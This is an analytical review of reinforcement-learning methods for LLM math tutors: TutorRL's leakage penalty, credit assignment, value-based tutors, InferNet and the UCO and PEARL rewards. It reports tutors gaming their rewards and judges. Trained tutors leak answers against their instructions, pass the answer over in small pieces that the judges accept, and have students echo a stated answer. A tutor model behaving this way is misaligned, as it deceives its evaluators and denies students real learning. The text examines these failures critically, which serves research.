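In the standard version, guiding the student and telling the answer earn the same reward at $\lambda=0.8$, but this threshold varies by problem. If the student would succeed only 10% of the time after guidance, telling adds 0.8 to the reward before the penalty and remains the better strategy until $\lambda$ reaches 1.6. If guidance already works 80% of the time, telling is better only until $\lambda$ reaches 0.2. A medium penalty can therefore stop the tutor from telling the answer on easy problems but not on hard ones, and most of the training problems are hard for this student.

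If the judge caught every leak, a penalty of 1 would be enough, because a dialogue with a leak would then earn at most 0 even after eight correct attempts. Larger penalties help only against leaks that the judge sometimes misses. Running the leakage prompt twice helps less than it might seem, because a model that misses a leak once is likely to miss it again.

GRPO only compares the dialogues on a problem with each other, so the penalty cancels out if the tutor leaks in all eight and the judge rejects them all. The update then depends only on the student's success, and it favours whichever dialogue told the answer most effectively. In the hard version, the eight rewards would be identical and the update would be zero. In both versions, the tutor can learn from the penalty only if some of the dialogues don't leak.

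### Six values of λ

A training run covered about a fifth of the 10,000 training problems, took 48 hours on four graphics processors and cost roughly \$400. The researchers then tested each tutor on 500 other problems. They replaced the Qwen judge with Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, so any tutor that had learned to exploit the Qwen judge's quirks would not benefit.

| λ | Solve-rate gain, in percentage points | Dialogues with answer leakage |
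|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor leaked the answer in nine out of ten dialogues, although its prompt told it never to reveal it. Alone, the student solves about 25% of the problems in the pool, and the untrained tutor solves about 66%. A gain of 36 points takes the student to roughly 61%, a little below the untrained tutor's rate, as one would expect if the student mostly copied the tutor's solutions, right or wrong.

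A penalty of 0.5 reduced leakage by 64 points and gain by only 5. This could mean that guiding this student works almost as well as giving the answer, or that the tutor found ways of giving away the answer that the judges accept. We can't tell which from these two columns.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as a control that trades the student's success against good teaching. The broad trend supports them, but leakage does not fall steadily as the penalty grows. It rises from 10.6% to 18.4% between 0.75 and 1.0 and is still 15.1% at 1.25. With 500 test dialogues, chance would shift each figure by about two points, so the eight-point rise probably comes from the training. The researchers report one result for each value, with no repeated runs to show the spread. The tutor trained at 1.0 is worse on both measures than the tutors on either side of it. Getting a particular leakage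 rate would therefore require training several tutors and picking one.

### Tutors that hardly ever tell

The researchers also trained a tutor without $r_{\text{sol}}$, so its reward depended only on the judges' approval. They used the same problems to compare it with other tutors, including LearnLM, Google's family of models adapted for teaching.

| Tutor | Solve-rate gain | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
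| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| The same, imitating dialogues that the judges accepted | 8.9 | 36.0% |
| The same, after a multi-turn form of DPO | 16.4 | 35.6% |
| Hard version, λ = 1 | 12.6 | 5.3% |
| Trained without the solve-rate reward | 7.6 | 3.4% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 1.5 | 2.6% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a tutor | 33.1 | 35.2% |

Without $r_{\text{sol}}$, the tutor performed much like LearnLM, with little leakage and little gain. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may avoid leaking so strictly that it fails students who need more direct help. That may be so, but the measure puts such a tutor at a disadvantage, because whatever a tutor gives away counts towards the gain. A gain of 1.5 points is weak evidence that a student would do better on another problem.

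The solve-rate reward had an effect beyond that of the judges alone. The standard version at $\lambda=1.5$ produced a gain of 21.2 points, compared with 12.6 for the hard version, at nearly the same leakage (5.4% against 5.3%). By the arithmetic above, the hard version is the better deterrent, but its reward for a rejected dialogue doesn't depend on whether the student learned anything, which may be why it taught less. Letting the hard version's tutor write private planning notes raised its gain to 20.5 points and its leakage to 6.9%. The same change at $\lambda=1.5$ lowered the gain to 17.0 and raised leakage to 7.4%, so the notes had no consistent effect on gain.

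The two offline methods didn't reduce leakage. Both learned from the untrained tutor's own dialogues, one from about 14,000 accepted replies and the other from 36,000 ranked pairs, with verdicts from the same kind of judge. This fits the earlier argument for online training, but the methods also differ in how they use the scores, so online training may not be the only cause of the difference.

### Answers in pieces

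Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print sample dialogues that show how the tutor gives away answers at two penalties. With no penalty ($\lambda=0$), the tutor was given a problem about an equation with an expression in the exponent. In its first message, it greeted the student, listed the cases to consider, solved each one and put the final sum in a box.

Tutors trained with a low penalty also leaked answers in a less obvious way. They did the reasoning and left the student only a sum such as "2+3=?". The dialogue still looks interactive because the student writes the result.

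Something similar happens in a dialogue with the tutor trained at $\lambda=0.75$, which the researchers present as an example of good guidance. In the problem, someone presses a calculator's square-root key instead of the square key and gets 9, and the student must find what the right key would have given. The tutor starts well by asking what the 9 implies about the number entered. The student answers vaguely that it must be a perfect square. The tutor then states that the number must be $9^2$ and asks the student to work that out, which only requires multiplying nine by nine.

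The tutor then says that 81 would have been the correct answer to the whole problem, adds that "we're not giving the answer away", and asks the student what the answer should have been. The student repeats 81, and the tutor congratulates the student on figuring it out alone. But 81 is the number that the person entered, and the correct answer is its square, 6,561. In another sample dialogue, DeepSeek-V3 got the same problem right, but it solved the whole problem for the student.

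A dialogue like this would earn little from $r_{\text{sol}}$, because a student who follows the tutor will write 81. The judge's instructions are less likely to prevent it. The leakage prompt forbids giving the answer in the first message, revealing all the key steps in one message, and walking through the solution without involving the student. It allows the tutor to confirm correct reasoning and clarify concepts gradually. A tutor that spreads the steps over several messages and gives the student a small calculation after each one comes fairly close to following these rules as written. The researchers used this prompt for both training and testing, so changing the judge model for the test guarded against the habits of one model but not against gaps in the prompt's definition of leakage.

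Macina and colleagues later also saw a tutor tell the student the answer and ask them to repeat it, which they call "answer-echo laundering". In *UCO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to rewarding correct answers for the same reason. They instead reward the tutor after every turn, partly for how likely the student model has become to reply correctly. That probability is computed given the tutor's latest message, so giving away the answer can raise it too. A second term counters this by rewarding hints that give one level less help than the level at which the student does best.

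### MathTutorBench and its pedagogical reward model

The leakage judge gives one verdict per dialogue. To assess individual replies, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that several of them had helped to build. It tests tutors on seven tasks, including solving a problem, finding the first mistake in a student's solution, and writing the next reply to a student. Its conversations come from MathDial and from Bridge, a set of 700 snippets of real online tutoring in which an expert teacher revised novices' replies.

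No single reply is the right one, so a separate model scores the replies. The researchers trained this *pedagogical reward model* on examples that contrast replies that guide with questions and hints with less effective ones, such as those that give the answer away. They tested it on pairs of replies from Bridge, and it scored the expert's reply higher than the novice's with high accuracy. A tutor's win rate is the share of its replies that the model scores above the human teacher's reply at the same point.

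On this benchmark, models that were better at mathematics were not always better at tutoring. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in solving problems, solved 88% of the word problems but had a win rate of 6%. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion weights, solved 60% and had a win rate of 64%. In longer conversations Llama's win rate fell to 45%, while LearnLM 1.5 Pro's stayed at about 65%.

TutorRL tutors trained with a penalty did better than the model they started from:

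| Tutor | Win rate, short conversations | Win rate, longer conversations | Problems solved | Right answer after a student's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 37% | 45% | 87% | 4% |
| Imitating accepted dialogues | 64% | 57% | 77% | 10% |
| TutorRL, λ = 0 | 39% | 48% | 86% | 7% |
| TutorRL, λ = 0.75 | 48% | 54% | 79% | 4% |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.25 | 57% | 61% | 83% | 5% |

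The training reward didn't include the pedagogical reward model, so the improvement isn't an artefact of training and testing on the same scorer. With no penalty there was hardly any improvement, which suggests that the tutor learned its teaching style from the judges and very little of it from the student's success. Imitation did better than reinforcement learning in short conversations and worse in longer ones.

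The researchers' claim that their training preserves the tutor's mathematical ability needs qualifying in light of the last two columns. They base it mainly on the hard version, which lost 0.7 points on GSM8K, a standard set of word problems. On the benchmark's problem-solving task, which also uses GSM8K problems, the tutor trained at $\lambda=0.75$ fell from 87% to 79%. The training did not cause the low scores for recovering after a student's mistake, since the untrained model already scored only 4%, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. A tutor so easily misled by a wrong answer in the conversation will sometimes confirm one, much as the calculator tutor settled on 81.

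A good score from the pedagogical reward model also doesn't rule out leakage, since the model rates one reply at a time. In tests by Macina and colleagues in 2026, Qwen3-14B gave away the solution in 98% of its own complete dialogues. But when it wrote single replies in the middle of MathDial conversations, the reward model scored them higher than the human teachers' replies 70% of the time.

### The same tutor, measured again

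The 2026 paper by Macina and colleagues also contains a new test of TutorRL-7B, which two of the paper's authors, Macina and Sachan, had worked on. In complete dialogues on 494 held-out problems, the released tutor leaked the answer 83% of the time (95% confidence interval 79% to 86%), and Qwen2.5-7B, the model it started from, leaked it 93% of the time (91% to 95%). Given these intervals, the difference from the 2025 figures is far too large to be due to chance.

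| | 2025 measurement | 2026 measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Main test of leakage | The answer at the outset, or the key steps without involving the student | The answer before the student has reached it, or the method before the student has made an attempt |
| Tutor's instructions | Never reveal the answer; guide the student | The same, plus not naming the method before an attempt, and leaving decisions to the student |
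| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 29% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 5% to 25%, for λ from 0.5 to 1.5 | 83%, for the released tutor |

Even if the released tutor is a poor one, that can't explain the figures for Qwen2.5-7B, an unchanged public model whose leakage rate more than tripled between the two tests. The tutor's 83% would be unsurprising if it had been trained without a penalty, but its model card describes a tutor that withholds final solutions when that helps learning. The card doesn't give the value of $\lambda$, so it isn't enough on its own to match the tutor to a row of the 2025 results.

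The stricter definition of telling probably accounts for much of the difference. Macina and colleagues include it in the prompt for their training judge, and presumably gave the test judge the same rules. Under their definition, a question counts as telling if it names or performs the key step, such as asking what the student gets by factoring out $x$. The calculator tutor's question about $9^2$ would therefore fail, although the 2025 paper presents the dialogue as a good one.

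A narrower definition would miss it. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) studies students who try to trick a tutor into revealing the answer. A program searches each message for the digits of the final answer, and a model then judges the flagged messages. The tutor's "81" does not contain 6,561, so the program would pass the dialogue. After several revisions of the judge's prompt, a check on 30 examples found that its agreement with human graders on tutor messages reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Neither of the two TutorRL measurements comes with a comparison between its judge and human graders.

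The tutors' prompt also changed, which may have hurt the smaller models. TutorRL-7B was trained with the shorter 2025 prompt, and the 2026 judge applied rules it had not been trained on. The rules can be followed, since Gemini 3.6 Flash leaked in only 7% of dialogues under the same conditions. Some of the 83% may reflect a 7-billion-weight model's difficulty in following detailed instructions. Because the judge, the definition and the prompt all changed together, the published results don't show how much each contributed.

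Training reduced leakage by both measurements, but leakage became rare by only one of them. The figure of 10.6% at $\lambda=0.75$ is useful for comparing tutors that went through the same test, which is why Wei and colleagues kept the 2025 problems, student and judge. It does not justify telling a school that nine in ten conversations are free of leakage.

In the same 2026 tests, the student model also attempted a new problem with the tutor's words hidden. It gained 0.13 after working with TutorRL-7B and 0.14 after working with the untrained model, so on that measure the training did not improve the tutor's teaching.

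## Choosing teaching moves when the reward comes at the end

When a whole lesson earns a single score, working out which turns earned it is the credit-assignment problem.

Suppose a student has to find the average speed of a trip that goes out at 30 miles an hour and returns by the same road at 50. The student answers 40, the midpoint. At turn 2 the tutor asks how long each leg would take if the road were 150 miles long. The student works out five hours and three hours but still thinks the answer is 40. At turn 5 the tutor wrongly says that the two speeds count equally. At turn 9 the student finally divides 300 miles by eight hours and gets 37.5. The question at turn 2 made this possible, although it didn't change the student's answer at the time, and the remark at turn 5 made the right answer harder to reach.

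GRPO, as TutorRL uses it, does not separate the two. Leaving aside its limits on the size of an update, it changes the tutor's weights in the direction

$$A_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where the sum runs over the tutor's $T$ messages in dialogue $i$. Each term is the direction that makes one message more probable, and the same advantage $A_i$ multiplies them all. If the dialogue scores above its group's average, the wrong remark becomes more probable along with the good question.

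Over many dialogues the mistake tends to average out. Suppose the tutor asks the good question in half of its dialogues and, independently, makes the wrong remark in half. The student's chance of passing is as follows:

| | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|
| With the question | 80% | 70% |
| Without the question | 30% | 20% |

Students who heard the question pass 75% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. That difference exceeds twice its standard error after about 12 dialogues. Students who heard the remark pass 45% of the time, compared with 55% for the others, and this smaller difference takes about 400 dialogues to become equally clear. Until then, whether training encourages or discourages the remark depends largely on luck and the other turns.

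Averaging also works only if the tutor sometimes asks the good question without making the remark, or makes the remark without asking the question. If the tutor made the remark whenever it asked the good question and at no other time, dialogues with the remark would pass 70% of the time and dialogues without it 30%. Training would then reinforce the remark, and more data would not correct this until the tutor happened to do one without the other.

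### Four moves and a description of the student

A tutor with fewer options at each turn needs less data to learn which ones matter. *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor* (Nam, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) limits the tutor to four moves: instruct, encourage, bring a distracted student back to the problem, or ask a question. A small policy picks the move, and Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet writes the message, with five examples of that move in its prompt. Training changes only the small policy, so it doesn't require graphics processors.

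The policy's input is a list of 25 numbers describing the conversation, rather than the conversation itself. To produce them, Claude answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the student is going off topic, asking for a repeated explanation or expressing positive feelings, and other models measure how much mathematics the student contributes. The list stays the same length however long the conversation gets.

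For training data, Nam and colleagues had Claude write 3,000 conversations about one average-speed problem, playing both the tutor and the student. The prompt described a sixth-grader who is weak at mathematics and easily distracted, gave the student a particular mistake to make, and included examples from real conversations between students and Khan Academy's AI tutor. A conversation ended when the student gave the correct answer or after 20 turns. The reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for reaching the limit without one, and 0 at every other turn.

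From these records, the program learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for each move $a$ in each condition $s$ of the student. As in fitted Q evaluation, this value predicts the total reward that will follow. If the tutor receives reward $r$ at a turn and the student's next condition is $s'$, training reduces

$$\left[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]^2$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The rule adjusts the value of a move towards the value of the best move in the condition it leads to, so credit for the final reward passes back through the conversation one turn at a time.

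Suppose the program has learned to assign a value of 0.8 to states where the student has worked out the two travel times and 0.1 to states where the student still relies on the midpoint. If asking the question at turn 2 leads the student to work out the travel times in 60% of cases, its value at $\gamma=0.95$ is $0.95\times(0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.1)$, or 0.49. If encouragement does so in only 20% of cases, its value is 0.23. The question gets credit for the student's progress, and a clumsy remark three turns later doesn't share that credit.

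This works only if the 25 numbers reflect the progress. One of them records whether the student is producing mathematical content, which is as true of a student who averages 30 and 50 as of one who works out travel times. If the other numbers are also the same, the program gives both students the same value and the question gets no credit.

Nam and colleagues attribute one of their results to this kind of loss. They trained a policy to copy the most common move in each condition, and it did worse than Claude with an ordinary tutoring prompt, even though the same sort of prompt had produced the policy's training data.

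### Trying moves that look promising

Learned values can also reveal moves that the recorded tutor neglected. Nam and colleagues searched the conversations for points where another move had a higher estimated value than the one a tutor imitating the data would choose. They took the 500 points with the largest differences and had Claude write a tutor message using the higher-valued move, then the rest of the conversation. Doing this five times for each point added 2,500 conversations. They used ordinary value estimates for this search because conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated values of the rarely tried moves they were looking for.

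The student solved the problem in 74.64% of the original conversations and 82.83% of the enlarged set, so about 93% of the added conversations must have ended in success. Nam and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the values already improved on the original tutor. But they prompted Claude to continue "until the student solves the problem" and gave it the total distance and several forms of the total travel time. Claude also wrote the student's replies, so a conversation could succeed because Claude was instructed to make it succeed.

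The test was a better check because separate models played the tutor and the student. Nam and colleagues ran 300 conversations with each of seven tutors, all on the average-speed problem, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. One tutor had only a prompt, and the other six came from applying three training methods to both the original and the enlarged data.

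They plot the success rates in a chart and describe the results as follows:

- Conservative Q-learning did best, particularly with the enlarged data, and substantially outperformed prompting on both sets.
- Ordinary value estimates also beat prompting, by less.
- Imitating the most common moves did worse than prompting with the original data and better with the enlarged data.

The prompt-only tutor had instructions not to give the solution explicitly, but the prompt that turned a chosen move into a message did not. A message written under "instruct" could therefore contain the answer, and the policy learned to choose whichever moves most often led to success. This difference can't explain the whole gain, since the imitating tutors also used the second prompt and one of them did worse than the prompt-only tutor. Nam and colleagues judged the tutors by the student's success rate, which doesn't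 show how much of the work the tutor did.

The learned policy did not carry over well to seven new word problems from GSM8K, where its advantage over prompting was too small to be significant. A tutor that imitated only the added conversations did better than both. The later conference version, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors*, reports that the approach improved simulated students' long-term outcomes on GSM8K by 50% compared with prompting. Its abstract gives no starting rate, so the 50% figure alone doesn't show how many more students succeeded.

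### A reward that ends with the answer

Nam and colleagues want the student to solve the problem independently, and they expect that planning for the whole conversation will stop the tutor from giving the solution away. But their conversations end once the student gives the correct answer, and a student who repeats 37.5 after the tutor has said it earns the tutor the same +1 as one who works it out. Planning twenty turns ahead gives the tutor no reason to hold back the answer if nothing after the answer affects its reward.

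Discounting strengthens the tutor's incentive to tell the student the answer, because a solution at turn $n$ earns a reward of $\gamma^n$. With $\gamma=0.95$, the tutor earns 0.86 if the student solves the problem at turn 3 and 0.60 at turn 10. Failure is discounted too, so a penalty of 1 at turn 20 lowers the return by only 0.36.

Suppose telling the answer gets 90% of students to repeat it correctly at turn 3, while the other 10% never give it. The tutor's average reward is $0.9\times0.86-0.1\times0.36$, or about 0.74. If patient guidance gets every student to give the correct answer at turn 10, the tutor's reward is 0.60. A tutor that maximizes this reward would tell the answer, even though guidance succeeds more often.

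The next table shows how the incentive depends on $\gamma$. Its last row gives the success rate above which telling at turn 3 earns more than guidance that always succeeds at turn 10.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student solves the problem at turn 3 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Student solves the problem at turn 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Student fails by turn 20 | −1 | −0.82 | −0.36 |
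| Telling pays if it works more than | never | 96% | 79% |

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 removes the reward for speed, but telling the student the answer still earns more reward on average than guidance whenever it succeeds more often. Discounting can be reasonable, since a student's time is valuable. It does harm here because the tutor can save most of that time by skipping the student's thinking.

### Dividing the final score among the turns

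Chi's group at North Carolina State University had met the credit-assignment problem in tutoring software that learned from student records. Its answer was to estimate how much each decision had contributed to the final score and then train on those estimates as if they were rewards that arrived at once. Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2021), in *InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks*, do this with a neural network $f$ that assigns a reward to every combination of state and action. Training reduces

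$$\left(R-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}f(s_t,a_t)\right)^2$$

where $R$ is the final reward, so the inferred rewards in each episode have to add up to the score that arrived at the end.

The total gain from one lesson can be divided among the tutor's moves in countless ways, but totals from many lessons narrow the possibilities. Suppose each lesson has three turns, and in each the tutor either asks a question or explains. A lesson with two questions and one explanation raises the student's score by 5, and a lesson with one question and two explanations raises it by 1. If every question contributes the same amount, and so does every explanation, a question must be worth 3 and an explanation −1. If every lesson had used two questions and one explanation, a question could just as well be worth 1 and an explanation 3. Like importance sampling, the method needs records in which the tutor varied what it did.

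The network evaluates each step using only that step's state and action. If a question at turn 2 helps only when the tutor returns to it at turn 9, the state at turn 9 has to record that the tutor asked it. Otherwise the network can't distinguish the useful return from the same words in a lesson where they didn't help.

Sanz Ausin and colleagues first tested InferNet in games where they knew the true rewards. In a small grid game, a standard learning algorithm that received only the final total did no better than moving at random. With InferNet's rewards, which divide up that total, it did as well as with the true rewards. InferNet beat the delayed reward in 32 of 40 Atari games but matched or beat the true immediate rewards in only 8. When learning only from recorded games, the grid-game algorithm needed about 150 of them with InferNet's rewards but only 10 with the true ones.

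### Results with students

Before InferNet, the group inferred rewards with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function together with its uncertainty. Like InferNet, this method assumes that the inferred rewards add up to the total. The group moved to a neural network because the Gaussian process needs all the records at once and its computing time grows with the cube of their number. The most detailed evidence with students concerns the Gaussian process method.

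The students were undergraduates learning to write logical proofs with a program called Deep Thought. For each problem, the policy decided whether the student would solve it or study a worked example. The reward was the student's score on a test after the lessons minus their score on one before, and neither test offered hints. Showing a student the solution to a practice problem therefore raised the reward only if it helped the student write other proofs alone.

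Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pedagogical Policy Induction*, trained one policy on the delayed reward and another on the inferred rewards. They tested the first in spring 2018 and the second that autumn, each against a tutor that chose at random. Neither policy did significantly better than random choice overall. Only the policy trained on the inferred rewards did significantly better for students with high pre-test scores. They conclude that the inferred rewards were crucial, but they did not compare the two policies in the same semester.

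Sanz Ausin, Maniktala and colleagues, in *The Impact of Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning on Student Performance*, trained a policy with inferred rewards on records from 786 students and compared it with a harder baseline, a tutor that followed the course instructor's rule of alternating problems and worked examples. In the second semester, the learned policy also showed students short messages, such as "The AI agent thinks you should solve this problem yourself", and a third group made these choices themselves. Scores fell from pre-test to post-test in every group because the post-test problems were longer.

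| | Students | Pre-test | Post-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2018, learned policy | 41 | 59.2 | 48.6 |
| Autumn 2018, instructor's rule | 43 | 57.4 | 54.0 |
| Spring 2019, learned policy with messages | 30 | 54.2 | 41.6 |
| Spring 2019, students' own choice | 30 | 50.3 | 34.2 |
| Spring 2019, instructor's rule | 23 | 49.9 | 29.4 |

The learned policy did no better than the instructor's rule in the autumn but significantly better in the spring (p = 0.046). The messages may have made the difference, as the paper's title suggests, but no group received the instructor's rule with messages. Students may work harder when a program explains why it is giving them a task, whether or not the task is a good choice.

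Scores under the instructor's rule fell by almost 25 points from one semester to the next, twice the learned policy's lead in the spring. Such large differences between semesters also weaken the earlier comparison of delayed and inferred rewards. The group has since used InferNet itself in two classroom studies and reports that it can improve learning while reducing training time.

### Comparing the remedies

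| Remedy | How a turn gets credit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole dialogues | It shares the dialogue's score equally with every other turn | Small effects take many dialogues to show |
| Learned values | By the estimated prospects of the student it leaves behind | The estimates depend on how the program describes the student |
| Inferred rewards | By its estimated part of the final score | The parts may not simply add up |
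| Fewer and larger moves | There are fewer decisions to credit | The policy can't control what happens within a move |

Comparing whole dialogues requires the fewest assumptions about the student but the most data. A TutorRL run uses eight dialogues on each of about 2,000 problems, or around 16,000 in total, which only a simulated student can supply. The logic tutor's policy learned from 786 students because it made only one choice between two options per problem.

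Larger moves can be combined with either learned values or inferred rewards, and usually are. But they give less control, which can be a serious problem for a tutor. For example, "instruct" covers both a small hint and the complete solution. If the solutions make students succeed, the hints get credit too, and the policy chooses "instruct" more often. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that four moves may be too few and suggest a finer list. Zhou instead combines choices about whole problems with choices about single steps. According to Sanz Ausin and colleagues' review of earlier work, this two-level approach improved students' learning relative to a baseline in a classroom study.

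A simulated student also lets a program replay a conversation from any point. Adak and colleagues describe methods that estimate a turn's contribution by simulating what follows it. For the average-speed lesson, the program would continue the conversation from turn 5 many times with the wrong remark and many times without it. This removes variation from the earlier turns but not the student's randomness. With pass rates of 70% and 80%, the program would still need about 150 continuations of each kind to make the difference clear for one turn of one dialogue.

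Rewarding signs of progress at every turn avoids the wait, but Adak and colleagues observe that such rewards are easier to game. Rewards at the end are noisier, and they reflect learning more closely only if the final score measures it. If InferNet divided up the rewards in the average-speed conversations, a turn in which the tutor states 37.5 would probably get one of the largest shares, because students so often answer correctly right after it. With that reward, better credit assignment would teach the tutor to give the answer sooner.

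## Tutors rewarded for the quality of the dialogue

A tutor rewarded for the student's answer has an incentive to supply that answer, so several research groups score the conversation instead. The score can come from an LLM judge with a list of teaching qualities, or from an estimate of the simulated student's understanding at each turn. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also used a judge, but only to subtract a penalty from the post-test score. Four projects from 2025 and 2026 used the quality of the dialogue as the main reward. *StudentSim* (2026) points out that this changes the target from a specific student's response to quality in general.

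### A reward for the student's confidence

Wei and colleagues use their method, Unidirectional Cognitive Optimization (UCO), to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems. They describe learning as a fall in the student's uncertainty. Nobody can compute the uncertainty of a student's whole state of knowledge, so they use a proxy. After each tutor message, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes five correct replies the student might give, and the program computes each reply's probability under the student model, Qwen2.5-14B.

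With the published settings, the *progress reward* for a turn is

$$r_{\text{progress}}=0.5\,\tanh(2\ln p)+0.5\,(q-0.7)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the most likely of the five replies, and $q$ measures how close the student's actual reply is in meaning to the nearest of the five, where 1 is a perfect match.

The first half of the formula barely increases until the student is nearly certain. Raising $p$ from 10% to 30% adds less than 0.01 to the reward, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 0.20. Because $p$ is the probability of the complete reply, word for word, a twenty-word explanation has only a 12% chance even if the student model gives each word a 90% chance. A one-word answer can easily reach 90%. As published, this half therefore favours questions with short, predictable answers, such as "What is 150 divided by 30?" The formula also leaves out how confident the student was before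 the message, so it doesn't measure how much the message increased that confidence.

### One step less help than works best

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term *zone of proximal development* for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. Wei and colleagues turn this idea into a *scaffold reward*. Gemini writes a hint at each of five levels, from an open question to a worked example, and the program computes how likely the student model is to reply correctly after each one. The target is one level less help than the level that works best. If the tutor's message is at the target level, the tutor earns between 0.5 and 1, with a higher reward when the student is more likely to succeed. Otherwise, the tutor loses 0.2 for each level its message is away from the target.

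The next table applies the rule to the average-speed problem, with invented chances for two students.

| Hint | Struggling student | Strong student | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What are you assuming about the two legs?" | 5% | 88% | −0.6 |
| "Think about time as well as distance." | 15% | 89% | −0.4 |
| "Average speed is total distance divided by total time." | 40% | 90% | −0.2 |
| "Divide 150 by 30, then 150 by 50." | 80% | 91% | 0.94 or 0.98 |
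| A complete solution to a similar problem | 90% | 92% | −0.2 |

The worked example works best for both students, so the target for both is the step-by-step instruction. The tutor therefore loses 0.6 for asking the strong student an open question, even though that student hardly needs help. The rule depends only on which hint ranks first, not on how much the extra help adds. A rule that picked the least help needed for, say, a 70% chance of success would have chosen the open question for the strong student and the instruction for the struggling one.

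Wei and colleagues reward each turn of the dialogue, but the program adds up these rewards before GRPO uses them. Every message in a dialogue therefore still gets the same credit, although they present turn-by-turn rewards as a remedy for the credit-assignment problem. The total does contain more information about the teaching than a final answer would.

### What the two rewards achieved

Wei and colleagues tested the tutor with the same 500 problems, student and judge as the 2025 TutorRL experiments. The student, Llama-3.1-8B, was not the one used in training, so it is somewhat harder for the tutor to pass by exploiting habits of the student it trained with. The last column gives the average score from MathTutorBench's pedagogical reward model.

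| Tutor | Solve-rate gain, in points | Leakage | Pedagogical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| UCO | 30.2 | 12.9% | 4.6 |
| UCO without the progress reward | 28.6 | 15.6% | 4.1 |
| UCO without the scaffold reward | 23.5 | 20.2% | 2.2 |

The UCO reward has no term for solving the problem, yet the student solved about as many problems as with TutorRL, which supports using process rewards. The scaffold reward contributed most, and removing it raised leakage by more than seven points. This fits the weakness of the progress reward, which a tutor can raise by making the student's next reply obvious.

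The lead over TutorRL is less certain. The paper describes the fall in leakage as 14.6 percentage points, but leakage fell from 15.1% to 12.9%, which is 2.2 points, or a relative fall of 14.6%. With 500 dialogues, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Wei and colleagues also report results on this test for other settings, and each published setting is the best one tried. When they gave the student's confidence a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the tutor did slightly worse than TutorRL on both gain and leakage.

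Three experienced teachers also compared the tutors' dialogues on 100 problems with GPT-4o's, preferring UCO's in 69% of cases and TutorRL's in 61%. Training UCO took 112 hours on eight graphics processors, nearly five times TutorRL's processor time, mostly because Gemini had to write replies and hints at every turn.

### A simulated student with a map of skills

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to score the finished dialogue on eight qualities, instead of computing the student's confidence. Its simulated student is also more elaborate. For each problem, a language model lists the skills that the solution requires, and fixed rules link each skill to its prerequisites. One of the paper's problems is to simplify $2\sqrt{28}-\sqrt{63}+6x\sqrt{7}$, which requires taking square factors out of the roots before adding the terms, so the first skill would be a prerequisite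 of the second.

The program records which skills the student has mastered and updates the record during the dialogue. The student also has a separate profile with five traits (activeness, perseverance, comprehension, expression and attention), so researchers can change what the student knows without changing these traits. At each turn, the program first uses the record and the profile to plan what the student will do, such as make a mistake, ask for help or wander off the subject, and then writes a reply that fits the plan.

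To test whether the simulated replies were realistic, Chang and colleagues took 1,000 moments from real tutoring chats and showed experts the real student's reply next to a simulated one. The experts picked out the real reply 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did so 63.3% and 65.3% of the time with the simulated students of two earlier projects, so the new simulated student is at best slightly harder to detect.

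### Combining eight scores

The judge scores accuracy, avoidance of giving away answers, completeness, cognitive load, use of guiding questions, encouragement to reflect, adaptation to the student, and emotional support. If the tutor leaves the lesson unfinished, all the scores become zero. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025), a tutor for clinical education, likewise combines several scores with a veto for critical failures.

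Chang and colleagues then have to turn eight scores into one advantage. The obvious method is to average them, but the scores that vary most then decide the outcome. Take four invented dialogues and two of the qualities:

| Dialogue | Accuracy | Leakage control | Advantage from the averaged score | Average of the two advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.73 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | +1.21 | +1 |
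| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.21 | −1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.73 | 0 |

Averaging the scores gives dialogue A a large positive advantage, even though it leaked more than B, because accuracy varies four times as much as leakage. PEARL instead computes a separate advantage for each quality and averages the advantages, so leakage counts as much as accuracy. The drawback is that dialogue D, which is mostly wrong, gets the same advantage as dialogue A, which is accurate.

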